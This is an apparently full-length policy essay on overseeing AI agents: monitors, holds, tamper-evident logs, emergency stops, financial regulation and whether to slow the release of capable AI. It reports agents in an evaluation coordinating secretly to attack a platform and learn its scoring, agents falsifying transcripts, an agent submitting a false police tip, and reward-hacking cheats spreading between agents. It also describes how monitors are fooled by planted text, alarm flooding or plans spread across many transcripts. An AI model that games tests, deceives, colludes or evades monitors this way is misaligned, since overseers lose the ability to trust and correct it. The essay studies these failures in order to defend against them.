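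Other failures come from the monitor itself. Like a spending cap, it may miss harm that adds up over many small actions. If it runs on the same model as the agents, the same planted text may mislead both. An attacker can also set off thousands of false alarms to hide a real one, because human reviewers can check only a limited number.

Holds can also do damage by delaying urgent orders, like the importer's before the typhoon. Systems that freeze many payments at once can leave the recipients short of cash. A hold therefore needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it expires. It makes sense to release routine orders at that point and to cancel payments that nobody could recover once sent.

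### Two warnings from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an evaluation of its agents' hacking skills in which each agent was supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents began communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to learn how the evaluation scored their work. Many agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible to pass without cheating.

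The agents organised themselves quickly. The first message appeared on 8 July, and the attack began three days later. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed parts of those assignments on. A monitor that reads one agent's transcript at a time could easily miss this kind of organisation, because the plan is spread over hundreds of transcripts.

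It isn't clear how much the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The group may therefore have attracted agents that were already behaving badly more than it led others to do so. The foundation also knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report the others or stop them.

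In the second case, a single agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages on 18 July when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It used a web form to submit a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model was told not to log in, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but was not told to avoid submitting forms.

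The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases. In some of these, Claude had worked around a restriction on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

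### Cheating that spreads after a monitor catches it

Experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cast doubt on tiered oversight's assumption that a harmful action stops mattering once the system has rejected it. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to use tricks to pass the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. When working alone, 7 per cent of the agents cheated anyway.

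Vaid then put agents in teams that could read one another's submissions. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Far fewer agents cheated when the same cheat was marked "rejected", which suggests that they treated acceptance as permission. But the record also showed them a method that worked, and many still copied it despite the "rejected" label.

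The most important result for oversight comes from a version with an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats. However, the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it then cheated. A hold should probably hide rejected work from other agents as well as block it. Vaid recommends testing this but has not yet done so.

The timing of a warning also mattered. In one experiment, an honest agent's warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. In another, where the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. A correction after the fact helped somewhat. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

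Agents may also need some way to stop the misconduct they report. In a September 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, one agent's fake proofs spread through a group of AI agents working on mathematics. About 24 per cent of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but according to tbreak, a technology website, they had no tools to stop the cheating. The group cleared its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. If agents could suspend one another, a malicious agent could use that power against honest ones. It might be safer to let an agent's complaint trigger a short hold and a check by someone else.

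Vaid's results are strong evidence about the situation tested but weaker evidence about agents in general, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about 16,000 of the 20,000 agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but on another problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. A company would have to test its own agents on its own work to know which of these results applies.

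### Logs and incident reports

A hold gives people time to investigate, but they also need records they can trust. Tomašev and colleagues want tamper-proof logs in a standard format so that investigators can tell what caused an agent's misconduct. They list seven possible causes, including a fault in the model, a malicious user, an attack by another agent and a faulty safeguard, and each has a different remedy.

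If each log entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, later changes to old entries can be detected because the fingerprints no longer match. This does not stop an agent from supplying a false entry in the first place. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated from the July incident, though only on a small scale. Software outside the agent's control should therefore write the log, and the service that receives an action should keep a separate copy.

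Reading agents' logs may be harder than keeping them. Three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to rely on what they called "often-unreliable AI agents" for much of the analysis, and used about $400,000 worth of computing provided by OpenAI. Their main assistant was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. One AI-written summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A reviewing model from a different developer would at least be less likely to miss the same things as the model under review.

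The investigation also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators could cover. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes any removal that affected its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that the investigators kept in mind while drafting that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders next time.

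METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones, The Decoder reports. A legal duty to do so would ease the pressure on investigators, because a company could not respond to criticism by refusing the next investigation. The law would need a sensible threshold for what counts as an incident. If every misdirected form qualified, regulators would soon have more reports than they could review, like the five reviewers with their 5,000 flags.

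### Emergency stops and undoing

The damage an agent does before a stop takes effect is roughly

damage per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes for the stop to reach every copy).

Knight Capital's faulty trading software lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, a firm loses $5 million while a person spends 30 seconds checking, so software has to make the first decision.

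An emergency stop can apply to anything from one action to a whole market, and wider stops are easier to enforce but hurt more bystanders.

| What stops | Who can stop it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The monitor or the receiving service | The agent may try another route |
| One agent | Its operator or provider | Copies may keep running, and tasks stay half finished |
| Every agent on one model | The model's provider | Many innocent customers lose the service at once |
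| All trading in one market | The exchange or its regulator | People with urgent needs can't trade |

Stopping an agent everywhere requires other services to recognise it, which is one purpose of agent identifiers. No provider can stop a downloaded open-weight model. Stopping an agent mid-task can also be dangerous. If it has sold a company's dollars but not yet bought the euros the company needs, the company is exposed to exchange-rate changes. A good stop procedure blocks new tasks, then finishes, reverses or hands over those already under way.

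In the best-known pauses so far, companies chose to stop their own work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily paused some training and cybersecurity evaluations after the incidents it had disclosed in July, and that OpenAI had also paused some work. These pauses show that a developer can halt its own agents, but halting agents run by many unrelated customers is much harder.

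Undoing an action works only if someone notices the error before the action becomes final. If a company takes a day to detect a bad payment and the money can't be recovered after an hour, the payment is irreversible in practice, even if the contract allows a reversal. The remedy is to detect errors sooner or delay the point at which actions become final.

Undoing an action also gets harder as other agents react to it. Suppose an order leads a supplier's agent to place three more orders, and each of those leads to another three. After five rounds, 363 other orders depend on the original, many involving companies that did nothing wrong. Compensating the people who lost money is then usually better than reversing everything.

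### What supervisors require and what they suggest

Financial supervisors have discussed these problems more openly than most. The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability acknowledged at a central bankers' conference on 30 June that existing frameworks, which the Bank helps to enforce, "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic.

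Breeden wants supervisors to ask whether the whole system can detect and contain agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. The Bank can use its simulations of AI traders, which also involve Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to explore whether markets need "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash. Breeden did not announce such a switch in the speech.

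On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates national financial authorities, published 12 draft "sound practices" for AI, addressed to firms' boards and senior managers. Four concern a firm's overall governance of AI, six cover risks during development and use, and two cover cybersecurity, computer systems and outside suppliers. The FSB did not intend the practices to become an international standard, and it says it did not write them to deal with the recent risks from the most advanced models. It asked for comments on whether they strike the right balance between AI in general and newer kinds such as agents, and promised a final report for October.

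Voluntary guidance can still become binding in practice. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises banks to keep a central inventory of their AI systems. If an examiner asks for that inventory, a bank will probably produce one even though the guidance is voluntary.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is voluntary too. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and powers before deployment and to choose which actions a person must approve. In the United States, six large AI and technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).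 Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place before the standards they are supposed to check.

| Measure | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on share trading by brokers' customers and systems | Binding since 2011 | Software that blocks orders above set limits |
| Human oversight under the EU's AI Act | Binding, but written for a narrow class of high-risk systems | People able to understand, override and stop the system |
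| Financial Stability Board's practices | Voluntary | Governance and risk management across a financial firm |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Limits on agents and human approval at chosen points |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines | Safety teams, outside auditors and internal controls |
| Market-wide kill switch | An idea the Bank of England is exploring | A halt or limit on trading when AI models malfunction |

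The US trading rule fits fast agents best because it requires an automatic limit that works without anyone reading each order, but it also has the narrowest scope. For most agents that buy supplies or fill in forms, no rule sets a deadline for the operator to detect a problem, stop the agent or tell the victims. General law still applies, as California's suit against OpenAI shows, but a court usually considers a company's precautions only after they have failed.

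### How reassuring is the record so far?

The incidents also support a more hopeful reading. The companies found and published them, and changed their procedures. OpenAI let in outside investigators about two weeks after the attack wound down, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that it promised tighter safeguards. Anthropic says its October cases had "minimal real-world impact". The false murder tip never reached a detective because the police site filtered it out as spam, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). That old, cheap defence worked against an AI agent, as people who expect existing systems to adapt would predict.

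The rate of misconduct in cybersecurity evaluations is a poor guide to the rate in commerce because the settings differ. In Anthropic's four incidents, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation, and the models ran without the safeguards used in released versions. A shopping agent has no hacking task and usually lacks the tools for one.

Anthropic's large scan is the best evidence that serious incidents are rare in the company's own records. It found the four known cases again and no others as severe. A scan that detected only 47 per cent of such incidents would have had a 5 per cent chance of finding all four, so this one probably detects at least half. That calculation favours the scan, because the engineers already knew what the four cases looked like when they designed the search.

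The agents acted much faster than people detected what they had done. The January incident came to light in August, and it took about two months for the police to hear of the false tip. The tip was harmless partly by luck, since a more convincing message might have passed the filter and wasted detectives' time. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that in her personal view it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. The small effects seen in 2026 can't confirm or refute that judgment about future agents. They do show that companies with large safety teams can find and correct such failures while the damage is still small, but most firms that will use agents have no safety team.

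### An unannounced drill

A supervisor could measure all of this on an ordinary working day at the company with 10,000 agents. Testers would plant 300 harmless imitations of harmful actions. A hundred would plainly break a written rule, a hundred would imitate harm that no rule mentions, and a hundred would look harmful only to someone who compared several agents' work. A reasonable pass mark would be to hold 95 in each group before they become final, while delaying no more than one genuine action in 1,000. That would mean about 500 mistaken holds a day, which one person could clear in just over four hours.

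The testers would then order an agent to stop while ten copies of it are running on different companies' computers. All ten should stop within a minute and leave a list of unfinished tasks. Outside investigators would have a week to explain what had happened, using logs that the agents could not edit. Everyone affected should hear about it within three days.

Anthropic's classifier might do well on the first hundred actions if they resembled the escapes it was built to detect. Most companies would probably fail on the second hundred, since the same gap in the instructions let the false tip through. OpenAI's July evaluation would have done badly on the third hundred, because hundreds of agents worked together for days. Anthropic would have failed the last part, because the Philadelphia police heard about the tip about eight weeks too late.

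## Choosing what to build first and whether to slow release

Few companies would pass all the drills proposed so far, and nobody can fix identity, payments, liability and supervision at once. People who agree that AI agents strain existing systems disagree about what to do. Some would build shared infrastructure before agents spread further, while others would keep agents in partly sealed markets. Some would let firms and courts adapt as problems appear, and others would hold back the most capable AI until society is ready.

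### Build shared infrastructure first

Chan and colleagues compare agent infrastructure to HTTPS, the standard that secures web connections. Online shopping depends on HTTPS to protect the card details people send to strangers, and browsers warn users about sites that lack it. Similarly, agents that could check one another's credentials could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked certain safeguards. An unsafe agent would then lose many of its chances to do harm, even if no inspector had found it.

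This strategy doesn't depend on predicting when AGI will arrive, because tracing payments and undoing mistakes would also help with today's agents. Its main weakness is that the companies best placed to build the infrastructure may not want all of it. Chan and colleagues note that the big social media companies never gave users fine control over their feeds, and that AI companies might be just as reluctant to let users limit profitable purchases or adverts. Shops may resist rollbacks because cancelled orders make demand hard to predict. Governments would have to require or pay for whatever companies won't supply.

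### Keep agents in partly sealed markets

In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues proposed that agents trade in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Outside information would reach the agents only through approved gateways. A person would check each payment, message or piece of code before it took effect outside the market. In an earlier paper, Tomašev and colleagues had suggested a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money.

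Suppose Alder, the pump maker, buys 20,000 credits for €20,000. Its agent spends them inside the market on other agents that collect prices, check suppliers' records and plan deliveries. The result is one proposed order for bearings, which a buyer at Alder approves and pays for in euros. If the other agents are fraudulent, Alder loses at most its credits, unless the buyer approves a bad order. Human approval becomes practical again, because the buyer checks one order instead of the thousands of messages behind it.

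Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because its agents could never order a bearing. But every channel that makes the market useful can also let problems spread beyond it, which they call the "leakage problem". The buyer sees the order but not the reasoning behind it. A very capable system could also flood reviewers with requests or manipulate them.

A separate currency limits how fast money can leave the market, but it doesn't limit how much people believe they own inside it. If companies held €50 million in credits and the market crashed, they would be poorer even if the exchange were closed. Fear of a closure might also make them rush to sell, as investors did under China's circuit breaker.

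Keeping the boundary in place is a collective action problem. Imagine ten companies that could each gain €3 million a year by connecting their agents directly to suppliers and banks. Each company that connects raises the risk of a wider failure, at an expected cost of €500,000 a year to each of the ten. It gains €3 million and bears only €500,000 of the cost it creates, so all ten connect. Each then bears €5 million a year in expected costs and ends up €2 million a year worse off than if none had connected.

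Banks and card networks could enforce a boundary for most payments, but payments made through x402 would bypass them. A boundary is more realistic in a single sector. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that high-risk sectors may need to test agents in a sealed environment first, while low-risk ones may not. A power utility could insist on such tests because it controls access to its equipment. It is probably too late to set a boundary for shopping, since agents already use customers' own accounts.

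### Let firms and courts adapt

Waiting lets people learn which problems matter before they pay to solve them. Suppose a safeguard costs *C*, the chance that anyone will need it is *q*, and going without it until someone builds it would do harm *H*. Building it now costs *C*. Waiting costs *q*(*C* + *H*) on average, so building early is cheaper only if

*H* > *C*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

A €10 million safeguard with a 25 per cent chance of being useful is worth building early only if waiting would allow more than €30 million of harm. Waiting therefore suits problems like Marta's jacket, where the loss is small, the victim notices it and a refund repairs it. It suits physical injuries much less well, and it works badly for price-fixing because customers who don't know they are overpaying won't press anyone to act.

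Existing regulation already slows AI in some of the most dangerous uses. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly, see "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" in highly consequential tasks, and US supervision of medical devices is one example. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* quotes this claim and counters with the example of a hugely influential website that had just released an untested update. The two examples are compatible because medical devices usually need approval before sale and websites don't, and most agents are closer to websites in this respect.

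Firms may also fail to adapt when they know the remedy but have little reason to use it. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss AI safety. Their report concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

Slow institutions are another difficulty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares politics to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. The regulators who introduced trading halts in five weeks acted quickly, but the comparison fits the EU's payment law fairly well.

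### Delay the most capable systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for delay in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* Aguirre accepts that safeguards can make a model refuse to help build a bomb, but argues that they do nothing about mass unemployment or concentrated power, which would result from permitted and profitable uses. Regulation may not help much either, since it is hard to imagine a law against letting AI run a company. People might adapt to such changes, Aguirre writes, but "only with much more time". The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

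This argument is strongest for systems that nobody yet knows how to control. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The argument is weaker for the problems in the earlier sections. Chatbots already flood courts with claims and existing models already keep prices high, so delaying better ones would not fix either problem.

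Aguirre also explains that delay is hard because each company or country in a race fears that the others will continue if it stops, so none of them stops alone.

#### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic slowed down alone, though only slightly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down enough to develop AI safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's announcement that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and helping banks or courts prepare was not among its reasons.

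Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure they consider slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Their figure is much smaller than six weeks because only one stage of one model is delayed, while research at Anthropic and its competitors continues. Outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway, as a reader of StanislavKrym's post asked.

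Waiting periods may have more effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In the forecasters' model, the longer wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the forecasters assumed the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They also favour a much longer pause, so they have some reason to stress how little a short one achieves.

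Even a five-month delay is less than a quarter of the 21 months EU firms will have to prepare for the new payment regulation. A longer delay would risk losing the US lead over Chinese models, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an international agreement.

Extra time also helps only if somebody uses it to prepare. Anthropic supported tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of AI development so society can prepare", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's proposed law would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development. These measures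 apply to AI companies and would not require a bank or benefits office to prepare.

### Objections to agent infrastructure

#### It may speed up deployment

Infrastructure that removes obstacles to using agents could bring on the harms sooner, and Chan and colleagues expect it to encourage adoption. But they point out that present obstacles such as unreliable agents and a lack of recourse deter careful users more than determined criminals.

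This reply is convincing for rollbacks and incident reports, but less so for payment and message protocols, which make agents more useful to everyone, including fraudsters. A protocol that lets agents hire one another should therefore come with a way to stop those agents.

#### It may fix early designs in place

Websites still rely on robots.txt, which shows how long a weak early design can last. Agent standards written in 2026 could still be in use after the agents they were written for have been replaced.

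However, developers are already making this choice, so waiting doesn't keep it open. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system whose users share add-ons and whose agents have their own social network. Ruan looked for public evidence of 64 functions of social institutions, taken from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. At most 19 per cent were present, mostly technical ones, and other agent systems had a similar pattern of gaps. Ruan concludes that people should design institutions for agents before social patterns "calcify".

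The percentage is rough because Parsons was describing human societies, and a network of agents may not need an equivalent of kinship. Still, the recurring gaps suggest that developers left to themselves build payments and messaging before enforcement. Standards bodies can limit lock-in by giving each version of a standard an expiry date and letting agents move their records between registries.

#### It may extend surveillance

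Chan and colleagues want a way to trace an agent to a person, but would not always require it. Tomašev and colleagues would admit an agent to their sealed market only if its owner's legal identity was on record. The market's operator would therefore have a fuller record of people's dealings than any one shop has on today's open web.

Having a trusted intermediary hold people's names protects them only where courts are independent. Asking for a legal identity only in riskier dealings, such as loans, protects them better.

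#### It may favour large firms

If certifying an agent costs €50,000 a year, a firm with €500,000 in revenue spends 10 per cent of its revenue on certification, while a firm with €100 million spends 0.05 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest lighter disclosure duties for small firms. This would need a rule about common ownership, or a large operator could qualify by dividing its agents among many small companies.

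Large firms can also shape the standards. Chan and colleagues warn that businesses funded by advertising may prefer protocols that make it hard for agents to block adverts. Small firms and consumer groups rarely have staff to spare for standards meetings, so governments could pay for them to take part.

#### Someone may capture it

Whoever runs a registry with the power to expel fraudsters can also use it to expel competitors or journalists. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could take over the central systems and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They call for overseers who remain accountable, but don't explain in detail how to ensure this.

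The hardest objection to answer is that administrators could abuse their power over agents' identifiers, because no technical design can guarantee that they will be honest. It would help to have one body issue identifiers, another revoke them, and a court hear appeals. But two bodies take longer to act than one, which is a problem in an emergency. A reasonable compromise would let either body suspend an agent for up to a day and require both to agree on anything longer.

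### Two agendas for 2026 and 2027

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the report from the May meeting, is an agenda for technical research with contributors from 13 countries. They made societal resilience a separate area of work because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone isn't enough. They found the most agreement on how to identify agents. They also found that tools for detecting and remedying harm were less mature, which is a good reason to direct new money to those tools. The contributors did not all agree on which research should come first. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including "least privilege", or giving an agent only the access it needs.

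Governments have an opportunity in 2027, when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact", as described in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would have four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
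- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. So far the compact is only a plan, and it mostly concerns AI developers. Governments could extend its incident reporting to companies that use agents. The G20 is a sensible place to do so, because the Financial Stability Board already reports to it.

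### An order of work

The tasks depend on one another, which suggests a rough order.

| Work | What it needs first | Who would pay | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending caps, logs and stop procedures inside a firm | Nothing shared, so it can start now | The firm | Its board, with pressure from supervisors |
| Rules for refunding hijacked purchases | Existing payment records, so it can start now | Banks and shops, through card fees | Card networks and payment regulators |
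| Audits of pricing agents | Legal access to sellers' systems | Large sellers | Competition authorities |
| A shared list of trusted identity issuers and a way to revoke identifiers | Agreement among banks, platforms and agent providers | Agent providers, through a fee per identifier | Standards bodies, then regulators |
| Fair limits on anonymous requests to public services | Proof that each request comes from a different person | Taxpayers | The services and their ministries |
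| Compulsory insurance | Identity and several years of incident records | Users, through premiums | Legislatures |
| Halts that cover several markets | Identity, shared monitoring and new legal powers | Exchanges and large agent providers | Central banks and market regulators |

Work on shared identity should also begin now, even though it will finish later, because many other tasks depend on it. For example, an insurer can't use an agent's record to set a premium if the operator can discard that record and start again. Tools for enforcing complicated agreements between agents are among those that can wait.

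Some of the money could come from a very small tax on transactions between agents, which Tomašev and colleagues suggest partly to discourage spam. A tax of a tenth of a cent on each of a billion daily transactions would raise €1 million a day. But it would also add 10 per cent to the price of a one-cent purchase, which might push such purchases onto systems that tax authorities can't reach.

Governments are already spending on related problems. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A shared identity system for agents would need its own budget, and no ministry is obviously responsible for funding it.

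### One readiness test for each task

Each task below has one criterion and a drill that would test it. The thresholds are proposals for regulators to argue over.

| Task | Ready when | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Investigators can name someone answerable for 99 of 100 transactions within two days | Testers place orders through chains of three companies' agents and give investigators only the final order |
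| Access | Ordinary applicants wait no more than a tenth longer during a flood of requests | Testers send ten times the usual number of applications to a copy of a benefits office's system |
| Payments | 95 of 100 victims of hijacked agents get their money back within the legal deadline | Testers plant hidden instructions on their own shopping pages, let them hijack test customers' agents and report the losses to 20 banks |
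| Liability | A small company can recover a proven €20,000 loss for less than €4,000 | Lawyers take the wrong-delivery-date case through a mock court, including collection from a broker with little money |
| Bargaining | Pricing agents stay within a tenth of the way from competitive to monopoly prices | A competition authority runs shops' real pricing systems against one another in a simulated market |
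| Supply chains and trading | A false alarm costs a supply chain no more than it would with a simple stock formula | Every company in one chain receives the same false port warning in a copy of its ordering system |
| Supervision | Every copy of a faulty agent stops within a minute | A supervisor orders a stop without notice while ten companies are running copies |

Regulators should also run several drills at once, because a bank that refunds 100 victims on time in a quiet week may fall behind if the same faulty agent has also disrupted its call centre.

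A failed drill could justify a much narrower delay than a pause in training. For instance, if banks can't give timely refunds for purchases made by hijacked agents, a payment regulator could cap agents' spending until the banks can, while people keep using the same models for everything else.
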